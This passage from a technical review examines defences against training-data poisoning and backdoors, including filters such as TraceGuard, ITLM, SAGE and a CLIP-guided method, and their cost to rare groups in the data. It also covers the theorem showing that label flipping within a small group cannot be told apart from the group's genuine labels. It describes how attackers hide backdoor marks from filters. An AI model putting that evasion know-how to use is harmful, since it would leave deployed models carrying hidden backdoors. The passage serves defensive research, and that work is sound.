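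The other reason is that a backdoor leaves a mark on the poison. In the Concept-Guided Backdoor, the poisoned captions repeat the attacker's phrase, and TraceGuard removed all of them without removing any clean examples. In the speech data, the poisoned recordings sound like one word but are labeled as another. When a filter can detect such a mark, it can remove nearly all the poison at a low false-positive rate, and the clean examples it removes are mostly ones the model doesn't need.

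The mark has to stand out to the filter, which may not notice the same things a person would. Anyone would hear the loud clap, but it masked the mismatch between word and label that the speech filter relied on. An attacker who knows the filter can also hide the mark. Using two alternative wordings in the Text-Guided Backdoor cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 12.7%, and attack success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

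None of these three studies tested label flipping in a small natural group. In such a group, a filter can detect a flipped label only by its conflict with the labels of neighboring examples, and genuine examples from unusual groups may show the same conflict. TraceGuard's results on unpoisoned data suggest that natural variety can make a filter delete many clean examples. When Li and colleagues combined data from several sources, the filter deleted 20% of it, at least twice the share it deleted from any single source.

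## What is lost when clean examples are removed

Filters delete the examples that fit worst or look most unusual, and these often have the fewest substitutes. The third premise of filtering, that the deleted clean examples are replaceable, therefore may not hold. It seemed to hold for CIFAR-10 and the speech commands because thousands of similar examples remained.

### Why rare examples look suspicious

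Training lowers the average loss, so a pattern that appears in 5,000 examples influences the parameters far more than one that appears in five. A rare, correctly labeled example therefore tends to keep a high loss until the network fits that particular example. Because ITLM scores examples early in training, it can discard these rare examples along with the mislabeled ones.

A high loss often comes with a large gradient. Research on differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, provides evidence that minority groups have large gradients. This kind of training shortens, or *clips*, every gradient above a set length. Clipping weakens an example's influence, though less than a filter, which removes the example entirely. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that clipping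 can suppress the gradients of minority and easily confused groups too much, and that setting a minimum clipping length improves accuracy for the worst-served class. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a similar effect mathematically.

When members of a rare group share distinctive features and a label, their gradients tend to point the same way, which can raise their SEVER scores. Before the network has fitted them, their representations are also likely to lie away from the rest of their class, and activation clustering and spectral signatures use this kind of separation to detect backdoors.

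### Random deletion and trimming compared

Suppose a clean training set has 9,600 examples from a common group and 400 from a rare one. If a defender deletes 500 examples (5%) at random, about 480 will come from the common group and 20 from the rare one.

Suppose a training set has 9,600 common examples and 400 rare ones, and the defender deletes the 500 examples with the highest loss. If 2.5% of the common examples and 65% of the rare ones have a loss above the cut-off, the filter deletes 240 common examples and 260 rare ones. The rare examples make up 4% of the data but 52% of the deletions.

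To estimate the effect on accuracy, assume that a model trained on $m$ examples of a group has an error rate of $200/\sqrt m$ percent on that group, and that the test data has the same mix of groups as the training data.

| Deletion | Common examples left | Error, common group | Rare examples left | Error, rare group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,600 | 2.0% | 400 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
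| 5% at random | 9,120 | 2.1% | 380 | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| 5% with the highest loss | 9,360 | 2.1% | 140 | 16.9% | 2.7% |

Trimming raises the overall error by only 0.3 points, which a defender might accept in exchange for security. Nearly all of that increase comes from the rare group, whose error rises by 6.9 points.

The formula treats all examples in a group as equally useful. Trimming removes the 260 hardest rare examples and keeps 140 easy ones, so the model would learn little about the rare group's hard cases, and accuracy on that group could fall further than the formula predicts. But if many of the high-loss common examples had wrong labels, deleting them could reduce the common group's error.

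### Why rare examples are hard to replace

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theory of why models need their rare examples. It starts from a definition of memorization. For a training set $S$ and a learning algorithm $A$, the degree to which $A$ memorizes the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

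Here $h$ is a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. If the value is close to 1, the model predicts the label correctly only when it has trained on that example, because nothing else in the data can replace it.

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common, and a long tail of others are rare. A training set of $n$ examples will contain exactly one example from each of many rare subpopulations. The model cannot reliably predict the label of such a subpopulation until it has trained on a member.

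The benefit of memorizing that one member depends on how common its subpopulation is. With 50,000 training examples, a subpopulation that makes up one in 50,000 inputs is worth learning, because others like it will turn up later at about that rate. One that makes up one in ten million is hardly worth learning. The two kinds can't be distinguished from a single example, so an algorithm has to memorize the useless ones to get the useful ones.

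Let $u$ be the number of training examples that are the only member of their subpopulation in the data and that the trained model gets wrong. Feldman proves that the algorithm's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus $\tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[u]$, where

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a^2(1-a)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[a(1-a)^{n-1}\big]}$$

and $a$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation with frequency $a$ appears exactly once among $n$ examples is $na(1-a)^{n-1}$. So $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once, and each one the model gets wrong costs that much accuracy.

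Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Each example that an algorithm doesn't fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its error. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, so an algorithm that fits none of these does worse than the best possible one by about 7 percentage points.

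A filter followed by retraining is also a learning algorithm, so the bound applies to it. In the Zipf example, a filter that deleted 1,000 of these single examples would raise the error by up to about 0.9 points. Deleting 1,000 examples at random would remove only about 170 single examples.

Mislabeled examples are a partial exception. When one belongs to a subpopulation with many other members, a classifier can learn the correct label from the others, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. An example that is the only one from its subpopulation is still worth memorizing as long as its recorded label is the most likely one. But Feldman's model covers random errors, not attackers, who can add enough wrong labels in one region to make the recorded label there probably false.

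The theory also assumes that the model can't work out a rare group's label from the other groups. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings apply to typical data sets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features, a benefit Feldman's account leaves out.

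### How much memorized examples contribute

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per data set, each on a random 70% of the data, and measured memorization by comparing the networks trained with an example to those trained without it. This avoided having to retrain many times without each example in turn. They also used these networks to measure how much each training image helped with each test image.

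On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Deleting all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for deleting the same number at random. The difference is small given that about a third of the data was removed, probably because the highly memorized images include outliers and mislabeled images as well as useful rare cases.

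The effect was much more concentrated in CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image clearly improved accuracy on a particular test image. They deleted the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the data, and retrained.

| Test images | Accuracy with all training data | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
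| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 images in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

The 888 images account for nearly the whole drop in overall accuracy, and 774 of them depended strongly on just one training image.

These figures measure the value of the deleted images, not the effect of a filter. Feldman and Zhang selected the images because they helped with those test images, so the loss is far larger than one would expect from deleting another 2% of the data. Some pairs were near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, but most were similar images from different sets of photographs. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs among handwritten digits, which vary little. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and the survey cites its results as support.

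Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They conclude that the trained network had already placed memorized images near the others in their class. A filter that uses representations may therefore overlook many rare examples if it is applied after full training. It is probably more likely to remove them when the representation comes from a network that never trained on them, as in the face experiments.

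### What trimming did to gaps between groups

Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, measured ITLM's effect on different groups. One of their data sets was COMPAS, which has 5,278 records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They divided it into four groups by gender and outcome. When they trained a logistic regression, the smallest group had the highest loss throughout training, so trimming the highest-loss examples would affect that group most.

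They then flipped 10% of the training labels, either choosing labels to lower overall accuracy (the general attack) or flipping those of one group (the group attack). They gave ITLM the exact fraction of the data that was clean. Under the general attack, ITLM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% on COMPAS and from 66.5% to 71.6% on synthetic data.

Roh and colleagues measured unfairness in two ways. *Demographic parity disparity* is the largest gap between one gender's rate of positive predictions and the rate for everyone. *Equalized odds disparity* is that gap among people with the same true outcome. Each cell below gives the disparity without a filter, with ITLM, and with ITLM plus a fairness constraint that the researchers added.

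| Data and attack | Equalized odds disparity | Demographic parity disparity |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, general | 0.123 / 0.145 / 0.044 | 0.093 / 0.094 / 0.025 |
| COMPAS, group | 0.668 / 0.573 / 0.084 | 0.648 / 0.547 / 0.024 |
| Income, general | 0.070 / 0.087 / 0.029 | 0.073 / 0.092 / 0.049 |
| Income, group | 0.095 / 0.144 / 0.047 | 0.127 / 0.105 / 0.034 |
| Synthetic, general | 0.557 / 0.424 / 0.064 | 0.400 / 0.380 / 0.006 |
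| Synthetic, group | 0.405 / 0.315 / 0.040 | 0.300 / 0.287 / 0.039 |

ITLM widened the fairness gap in five of the 12 comparisons and narrowed it in seven. The clearest increase was on the income data under the group attack, from 0.095 to 0.144. Roh and colleagues illustrate the problem with COMPAS under the general attack, but the increases there were no larger than the variation between runs. Trimming can therefore make a model less fair, but it often made the model fairer, perhaps because removing poison helps most where the poison did the most damage.

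Each gender makes up a sizable part of the data, so these results provide little evidence about very small groups. A disparity can also shrink because the better-served gender does worse.

With the constraint, the algorithm still goes through the examples from lowest loss to highest, but it skips any example that would push its gender's share of the class above a limit. The limits change during training to allow more examples of the gender with the higher loss, and a gender that still has too few examples gets extra weight.

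This cut every disparity to 0.084 or less, with little loss of accuracy. On COMPAS under the general attack, accuracy was 52.1% or 54.4%, depending on which disparity the constraint targeted, compared with 53.6% for plain ITLM. Much of the benefit came from the extra weight. On the synthetic data under the general attack, equalized odds disparity was 0.064 with the full method, 0.070 without the limits and 0.233 without the extra weight.

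Trimming first and correcting for fairness afterwards worked less well. On COMPAS under the group attack, the two versions that Roh and colleagues tried left equalized odds disparities of 0.315 and 0.436, compared with 0.084 for the constraint. The fairness correction could not use the examples that ITLM had already deleted.

The constraint restored balance between the genders more than it restored accuracy. An earlier method, FR-Train, reached 62.0% on COMPAS under the general attack with separate clean data, but only 50.2% when that data was as noisy as the training set. The constraint also requires the defender to know every example's group. A defender can record gender but can't list every cluster of similar faces that an attacker might choose. If the poison is inside the protected group, the extra weight may amplify it.

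### The conflict with methods that protect rare groups

Some methods protect rare groups without using group labels. They give high-loss examples more weight, while trimming gives them none. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) trains a model to do well on the part of the data where it performs worst. One version, CVaR (conditional value at risk), minimizes the average loss on, say, the worst 10% of examples, which gives those examples ten times their usual weight and the others none.

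*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that DRO did worse than ordinary training on COMPAS and that its accuracy fluctuated widely from one training round to the next. The researchers suspected that outliers were the cause. Five times, they trained an ordinary model and deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, removing 1,000 of 5,049 in total. DRO then became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the trimmed data, DRO again got much worse, while ordinary training hardly changed.

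In each batch, DORO ignores a small share $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest loss and applies distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 with $\varepsilon=1\%$, it would ignore the ten examples with the highest loss. If DRO trains on the worst 10% of the remainder, it would use the next 99. A rare clean example thus gets either no weight or about ten times its normal weight, depending on a small difference in loss.

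The next table gives accuracy on the worst-served group.

| Data | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Trimming a little of the data can help the worst-served group, at least when the rest of the method emphasizes hard examples. But on CelebA, CVaR also lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in held-out data to choose the settings and the final model, and found it very hard to choose a good model without those labels.

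Zhai and colleagues then varied $\varepsilon$ on CelebA while keeping the other settings fixed. As $\varepsilon$ increased, accuracy for the worst-served group rose and then fell, peaking at $\varepsilon=0.5\%$. They suspect that about 0.5% of the data is noise. The smallest group in their tests makes up about 0.8% of CelebA, so larger values of $\varepsilon$ could remove many of its members from a batch, although they didn't report which examples DORO ignored.

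DORO doesn't delete examples permanently, so one it ignores in one pass can count in the next. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO for having no guarantee of convergence and for using a filtering method that can fail even on the simpler problem of estimating an average from contaminated data.

### Recent measurements by group

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested EPIC, a poisoning defense that drops examples with isolated gradients during training. The tests used CelebA and Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which a few birds appear against an unusual background. On Waterbirds, EPIC removed nearly all the poison in some tests, but it also removed examples from under-represented groups at a higher rate than those from well-represented ones. Accuracy on the worst-performing group fell, with the largest drop on CelebA. According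 to the paper, average accuracy makes such defenses look better than they are.

Research on accidental label errors has found more extreme cases. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from a filtered data set. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports this happening with Co-teaching, a method in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other. On skin lesion images with about 20% label noise, Co-teaching kept almost all the clean examples of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every clean example of two minority classes, and accuracy on both was zero. The clean examples in those two classes had a higher loss than most mislabeled examples in the data set.

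A better score can save some of these examples. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) studied food images paired with text, at a noise rate of 50%. About 11% of the correctly labeled examples had a loss above the data set's median, so a filter that kept only the half with lower loss would have removed all of them. The paper's method kept 56% of them.

Which examples are deleted matters more than how many. *RCAP* (2026) deletes data to make training more efficient, and takes classes into account. On ImageNet, Waterbirds and CelebA, it achieved higher accuracy on the worst-performing group than training on all the data, even after removing 90% of the examples. It removed mostly examples from large classes and kept most or all of those from small ones, which left the classes more balanced.

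These studies measured uneven deletion for EPIC and Co-teaching. Of the five filters covered here, only ITLM has been tested for its effect on gaps between groups, with mixed results. The claim that TRIM, SEVER, activation clustering and spectral signatures delete rare clean examples at a higher rate on real data is still an inference from their scores. The loss from activation clustering on faces was measured, but the clean images whose removal caused it were not identified.

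### When filtering improves accuracy

Feldman's theory implies that deleting some examples should help. A mislabeled example from a common subpopulation trains the model toward the wrong label, and deleting it loses no useful information because the rest of the data already shows the right one.

The lower error that Diakonikolas and colleagues saw on the drug data with little poison may be an example. They suspected that natural outliers were the reason, but did not check whether the deleted compounds were errors or merely unusual. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), which includes tests on medical images, fine-tuning a model on data with the detected label errors removed reduced its test error by 33.8%.

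Removing examples with suspicious labels doesn't always help, even when there are many of them. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested this on 870,514 apps, using a model that predicts which ones will disappear from the store. Before any deletions, the model's AUC was about 0.79, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Deleting the 7,598 apps that all three mislabeling detectors flagged lowered the AUC by 0.0003. Deleting the 264,694 that one detector flagged lowered it by 0.0232, and no deletion improved it. The paper attributes the losses partly to useful information in the flagged apps.

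In all three cases, the reported figures are for overall performance and not for rare groups.

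## Whether any algorithm could separate poison from a rare group

Each failure so far involved a particular filter, so a better score might have prevented it. In their paper on subpopulations, Jagielski and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions no score can. If an attacker adds as many mislabeled examples to a group as it has genuine members, no algorithm can tell from the training data alone which labels are genuine. Real models only partly satisfy the assumptions, and the theorem doesn't apply to a defender with information from outside the training set.

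### The theorem and its premises

The theorem concerns labels of 0 or 1 and has four premises:

- The inputs fall into $k$ groups that don't overlap, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to.
- The learner gives every member of a group the same label, and chooses it using only the labels of that group's training examples. Jagielski and colleagues call such a learner *locally dependent*.
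- The learner picks the label that produces the fewest errors on those examples, which is the majority label.
- The attacker can add a copy of every training example in the smallest group, with its label flipped.

With $n$ training examples, the smallest group has at most $n/k$ members, so the attack needs at most $n/k$ poison points. According to the theorem, any learner of this kind has less than a 50% chance, after such an attack, of returning the classifier it would have learned from clean data.

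### Why the labels cannot settle the question

In the earlier example with white vans, the training set held 200 genuine photographs labeled "van", and the attacker added 200 labeled "truck". If vehicles of this kind were really trucks and the attacker had instead added the 200 photographs labeled "van", the training set would be the same, provided the photographs themselves are alike. An algorithm that is given only this set must behave the same way in both cases, so if it is right in one, it is wrong in the other. It can do no better than choosing between the labels at random, which is right half the time.

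An exact poison budget like TRIM's wouldn't help the algorithm, because the number of poisoned examples is 200 in both histories.

The published proof is slightly different and has a small gap. It assumes that the flipped copies change the group's majority label, but copying every example with its label flipped always produces an exact tie. A learner that breaks ties at random keeps its original answer exactly half the time, not less than half, and one that breaks ties in favor of the original label always keeps it.

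One more poison point closes the gap by giving the false label a majority. If the group already contains at least one example with the minority label, the attacker can instead add only examples with that label, which takes fewer poison points than the group has members. For a group with nine 0s and one 1, adding nine more 1s gives that label a majority.

### How many poison points are enough

The limit of $n/k$ is loose when groups differ in size. Jagielski and colleagues consider 1,000 training examples in five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the population. Here $n/k$ is 200 poison points, but the smallest group should have only about ten members, so 20 poison points will nearly always be enough.

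To show how often, they use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count can exceed its average. If the group's average count is $\mu$, the usual form for its actual count $X$ is

$$\Pr[X>(1+\delta)\mu]<\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2\mu}{2+\delta}\right)$$

Here $\mu=10$, and $\delta=1$ corresponds to a count above 20. The bound is $\exp(-10/3)$, or about 3.6%, so 20 poison points are enough with probability at least 96.4%. The paper has $2\delta$ instead of $2+\delta$ in the denominator, which gives $\exp(-5)$ and a probability of 99.3%.

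The printed formula isn't valid in general, but the conclusion holds in this example. An exact binomial calculation gives a probability of over 99.8% that the group has at most 20 members, and about 99.7% that it has at most 19, in which case 20 poison points outnumber it.

*Fragile Giants*, which uses the standard bound, extends the theorem from the smallest group to any group. Its attacker relabels existing examples instead of adding new ones, which takes fewer changes. In a group of ten examples with the same label, relabeling six is enough, while an attacker who can only add examples needs eleven.

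### Which algorithms the theorem covers

Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier research showing that nearest-neighbor classifiers, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than examples can all behave in this local way. For neural networks, the evidence consists of experiments and of proofs for certain shallow, wide networks.

The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees for TRIM, ITLM and SEVER, which cover different models and bound a different error. It also doesn't strictly apply to these filters, because they compare examples across the whole data set and so are not locally dependent. But the argument from the two histories applies to any algorithm, as long as the rest of the data contains no information about the group's correct label.

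The rest of the data often offers a clue. White vans have the same shape as other vans, so thousands of blue and gray vans in the training data are evidence against labeling a white one "truck". A locally dependent learner would not use this evidence. An algorithm that uses it can do better than guessing, but it will make mistakes on groups that really differ from their neighbors. If a rare kind of van looks like a truck, the neighboring examples support the attacker's label.

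### How closely real models fit the premises

As poison is added, a locally dependent learner's accuracy on the targeted group would fall all at once. If the group's genuine members all had the same label, a group poisoning rate of $\rho=0.5$ would have no effect, and a rate of 2 would reduce accuracy to zero. In the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, no group fell to zero accuracy even at $\rho=2$.

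On the large CIFAR-10 model, the highest target damage in any group was 42.6 points at $\rho=0.5$, 73.8 at $\rho=1$ and 74.2 at $\rho=2$. The attack did serious harm at $\rho=0.5$, where the theorem predicts none, and fell short of the complete failure that the theorem predicts at a higher rate. Members of a real group differ from one another, so a little poison probably changes the predicted label for some, while others keep theirs despite much more. Some of the damage at low rates may also come from groups whose genuine members don't all share a label.

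How local a model's behavior is depends on whether the model groups the inputs together. Jagielski and colleagues tested this by using ResNet-50 to choose the CIFAR-10 groups and attacking a different network. At $\rho=1$, damage in the five worst-hit groups averaged 15.7 points, compared with 61.6 when the groups came from the same kind of network as the one attacked.

They also found evidence of local behavior using the attack from *Witches' Brew*, which is designed to change the predictions for particular images. With 500 poison images, the attack changed 7.2% of the predictions on average when the 30 targets were random images from one class, and 13.4% when they came from a single cluster within a class. Images that a network represents similarly tend to be misclassified together, though even within a cluster the attack failed on most targets.

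### Why some groups resist

In the theorem, the smallest group is always the easiest to attack. This follows from local dependence, which lets a learner mislabel one group without changing its answer for any other. Most models can't isolate groups this cleanly. A linear classifier, for example, has a single boundary, and moving it far enough to misclassify one group may also misclassify parts of others.

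*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* measures this cost for linear classifiers. The researchers first look for a target model, one that misclassifies at least half of the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. They then compare its loss on the clean training data with that of the clean model:

$$\text{loss difference}=L(f_{\text{target}};D_{\text{clean}})-L(f_{\text{clean}};D_{\text{clean}})$$

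If the correct and harmful models have nearly the same loss on the clean data, a little poison is enough to make training produce the harmful one. If the harmful model's loss is much higher, it must also misclassify or poorly fit many clean examples outside the group, and the attacker needs enough poison to outweigh them all. On both the synthetic data and the income data, the loss difference was closely related to the amount of poison needed.

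On synthetic data with two features, nearly all groups were easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily. A group's vulnerability depended more on the group itself, including its position relative to the others, when the classes were well separated.

The researchers counted an attack as successful once it changed half of the group's predictions. Their earlier tests had required it to change all of them, but they found that a few outliers often determined how much poison the attack needed. This fits the fact that no group fell to zero accuracy, because predictions for a group's outliers depend less on the label of its typical members.

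The loss difference is more useful to a defender than group size, but it is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires clean data and a list of groups to check. The researchers found some recognizable traits associated with vulnerability in selected groups of people, but those traits didn't generalize well to other groups.

### How model size changes the picture

A model with more parameters can draw a more complicated boundary, so it can change its answer for one group without changing its answers for nearby groups. *Fragile Giants* shows this on synthetic data with 25 groups. Poison in one group barely moved the boundary of a logistic regression, because correctly labeled examples from nearby groups held it in place. But a network with two layers and 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned group.

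The paper describes this with $\delta$, a limit on how far a model's predictions for one training example can differ from its predictions for the example's whole group. At $\delta=0$ the learner is locally dependent, as in the theorem. The researchers expect larger models to have a smaller $\delta$, but their experiments measure target damage instead of $\delta$.

They compared models of different sizes on three data sets, relabeling members of the attacked group until false labels outnumbered correct ones by two to one. The largest models suffered more damage than the smallest on all three:

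| Data | Models compared | Extra damage in the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression and small networks | 89% |
| Online comments | Four versions of BERT | 45% |
| CelebA (faces) | Three ResNets | 22% |

These percentages are relative, so 89% means nearly twice the damage.

Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. For example, 314 non-toxic comments mentioned Buddhists, and the attack lowered accuracy on this group by 2 points in the smallest BERT and by 82 in a larger one. In the largest groups, the attack changed so many labels that it damaged every model about equally.

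In the smallest groups, the attack did little damage to any model, averaging 4 points for comments and 9 for faces. The theorem would lead one to expect the opposite. *Fragile Giants* defines its groups by recorded attributes, and a network may never have learned to treat a few dozen such examples as a group. Jagielski and colleagues used equally small clusters in their face experiments, but there the attacker chose clusters whose members a network already represented similarly.

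The low figures on comments may have another cause. The five smallest groups tested consist entirely of toxic comments, the rarer class. If the clean model already misclassified many of them, the attack could not lower accuracy much further.

The differences between data sets also fit the theorem's first premise, that the learner knows each input's group. In the income data, the model's inputs include race, gender and education, and damage reached about 80 points for groups that made up 3% of the training set. In the face data, a network has to infer attributes such as age from pixels, and damage reached about 25 points for groups with the same share. Larger models are better at such inferences, so their greater accuracy may come with the vulnerability that the theorem describes.

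### The same problem with backdoors

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* makes a parallel point about triggers. Suppose that 3% of the photographs labeled "cat" show a small red tag, and that a network has learned to use the tag as evidence for "cat". An attacker may have added the tag to pictures of other animals, or an animal shelter that puts red tags on its cats may have contributed many of the photographs. In either case, the tag and the label would occur together.

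A person could see whether the animals in the photographs are cats. To tell poisoned photographs from clean ones, an algorithm needs an assumption such as latent separability, on which activation clustering and spectral signatures rely. The problem is still less severe than for label flipping within a group, because the trigger is a pattern that a filter can search for.

### Twenty-two verified examples

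Jagielski and colleagues note that their theorem covers only defenses without human input. They suggest that a varied and carefully annotated validation set could reveal an attack, but caution that the defender would need to know which groups are at risk. In the theorem's simplified setting, a single example with a trustworthy label would show whether its group was poisoned or just rare.

Defenses that use trusted data have usually needed more. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), several require 100 or 1,000 examples known to be clean, and one uses 20% of the training set. In one of the defenses that use 100 examples, a single poisoned image among them made detection worse than chance.

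SAGE uses only 22 verified examples on CIFAR-10, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poison images. It compares every other training image with these 22, using a network trained on a separate data set, CIFAR-100. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, the score is

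$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The number $\tau$ controls how much more the closest images count. If the two poison images each have a weight of 3 and the 20 clean ones each have a weight of 0.2, the score is $6/(6+4)=0.6$. SAGE deletes every image that scores at least 0.5, so the defender doesn't have to set a removal budget.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against *clean-label* attacks, which alter images slightly but keep their correct labels. Three of the attacks targeted single test images, using 500 poison images each. SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 in each attack. It deleted 769–995 images per attack, and 35–51% of those were clean. Attack success fell from 15–100% to at most 5%, or one success in 20 trials.

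The accuracy results are harder to interpret. For the attack from *Witches' Brew*, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%, but it fell just as much with a rival filter that deleted only about 200–240 of the 50,000 images. Deleting so few images is unlikely to lower accuracy by 5 points, so much of the loss probably has another cause, such as a difference in training.

SAGE did less well against four backdoor attacks that poisoned 1% of the training set. Each cell in the next table shows attack success, then clean accuracy, in percent.

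| Attack | No defense | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 / 95.2 | 13.1 / 92.8 | 4.3 / 90.2 | 12.4 / 90.5 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 / 94.7 | 27.2 / 94.9 | 89.2 / 94.7 | 89.6 / 94.3 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 / 94.7 | 46.2 / 94.7 | 93.8 / 94.5 | 56.1 / 94.3 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 / 94.5 | 34.0 / 94.0 | 93.8 / 94.1 | 76.1 / 94.0 |

On the last three attacks, SAGE clearly did better than the two filters without trusted data and lost almost no accuracy, but the backdoors still worked on 27–46% of the triggered images. FLARE, a recent filter, cut the backdoors' success rate to 7–10% on those attacks but left accuracy at only 46–55%.

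The figure of 22 examples also understates the work. When 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who never made a mistake would have to check about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images in attacks of this kind. At that rate, finding two would take about 1,400 checks. Investigators of a known incident might find poisoned images faster.

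### Why SAGE would not break the tie

SAGE scores each training point from its image alone, ignoring its label. This is reasonable for clean-label attacks, in which all labels are correct. But in a subpopulation attack with flipped labels, the poison consists of genuine photographs, so poisoned and clean members of the group get similar scores, and SAGE would tend to keep both or delete both. If an inspector verified one of the mislabeled white vans as poison, that could lead SAGE to delete the correctly labeled ones too.

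A version that also compared labels might avoid this, because a verified photograph of a white van labeled "van" would then count against similar photographs labeled "truck". Han and colleagues did not test attacks on natural groups.

One experiment with SAGE is still relevant to rare groups. When the two clean images per class were replaced with the same number of clean images drawn at random from the whole data set, SAGE deleted 1,500–2,200 clean images, up from about 200. In a random draw of 20 images from ten equally common classes, a given class has a 12% chance of being absent, and genuine images from an absent class have no close match among the verified clean ones.

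The same should happen within classes. A group that makes up 1% of the data has an 82% chance of being absent from 20 random images, and drawing equally from each class doesn't guarantee that it will appear. This is an inference, because Han and colleagues don't report which clean images SAGE deleted.

### Borrowing knowledge from CLIP

A defender can also get outside information from a model trained on other data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, the image–text model that TraceGuard also relies on. CLIP can classify images into named classes without training on the defender's data, so the defender needs no verified examples.

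The method computes two losses for each training example. One is CLIP's loss on the recorded label, which is high if the image and label don't match. The other is the loss of a network trained on the suspect data for five passes, which is unusually low if a trigger makes the label easy to learn. The method treats an example as suspect if it is among the 10% with the highest CLIP loss or the 10% with the lowest network loss.

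Xu and colleagues then continue training the network. It learns the labels of examples that look clean by both measures. At the same time, it unlearns the recorded labels of suspect examples and moves toward CLIP's predictions for them.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of 11 backdoor attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. The success rate of FLIP, the backdoor attack that changes only labels, fell from 99.2% to 0.5%. This is the most encouraging result for defending against flipped labels in a natural group, because CLIP can recognize a mislabeled photograph even if poisoned examples outnumber genuine ones.

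Accuracy sometimes fell, as in the clean-label attacks on German street signs, where it dropped from 98.4% to 94.7% on average. The suspect set always contains 10–20% of the data, however little of the data is poisoned. When 5% is poisoned, as on CIFAR-10, at least half of the suspect examples are clean, and the network unlearns their correct labels too.

The defense also depends on CLIP being accurate on the subject of the data set. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, CLIP classified only 13.4% of the images correctly, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary trained network. After the defense, one of three attacks on SVHN still succeeded 100% of the time. The success rates of the other two fell to 0.1% and 8.6%, because the second loss, from the network itself, still exposed the poison.

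Xu and colleagues tested weaker versions of CLIP by adding random noise to its outputs. The defense kept attack success at or below 5% even when CLIP's accuracy was 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on a small version of ImageNet. But random noise affects all groups alike. If CLIP consistently misclassified a rare kind of van as a truck, the attacker's label would have a low loss and the correct label a high one. The defense would then unlearn the correct labels and move the network toward CLIP's error.

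CLIP's own training data comes from the web, where attackers can also plant poison. Han and colleagues cite research showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, by buying expired web domains. In a test with a simple patch as the trigger, Xu and colleagues found that their defense still worked when CLIP had a backdoor, even one with the same trigger and target class.

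### How much trusted data would reach a rare group

If a group makes up a share $w$ of the data, a random trusted set of $s$ examples contains at least one member of that group with probability $1-(1-w)^s$.

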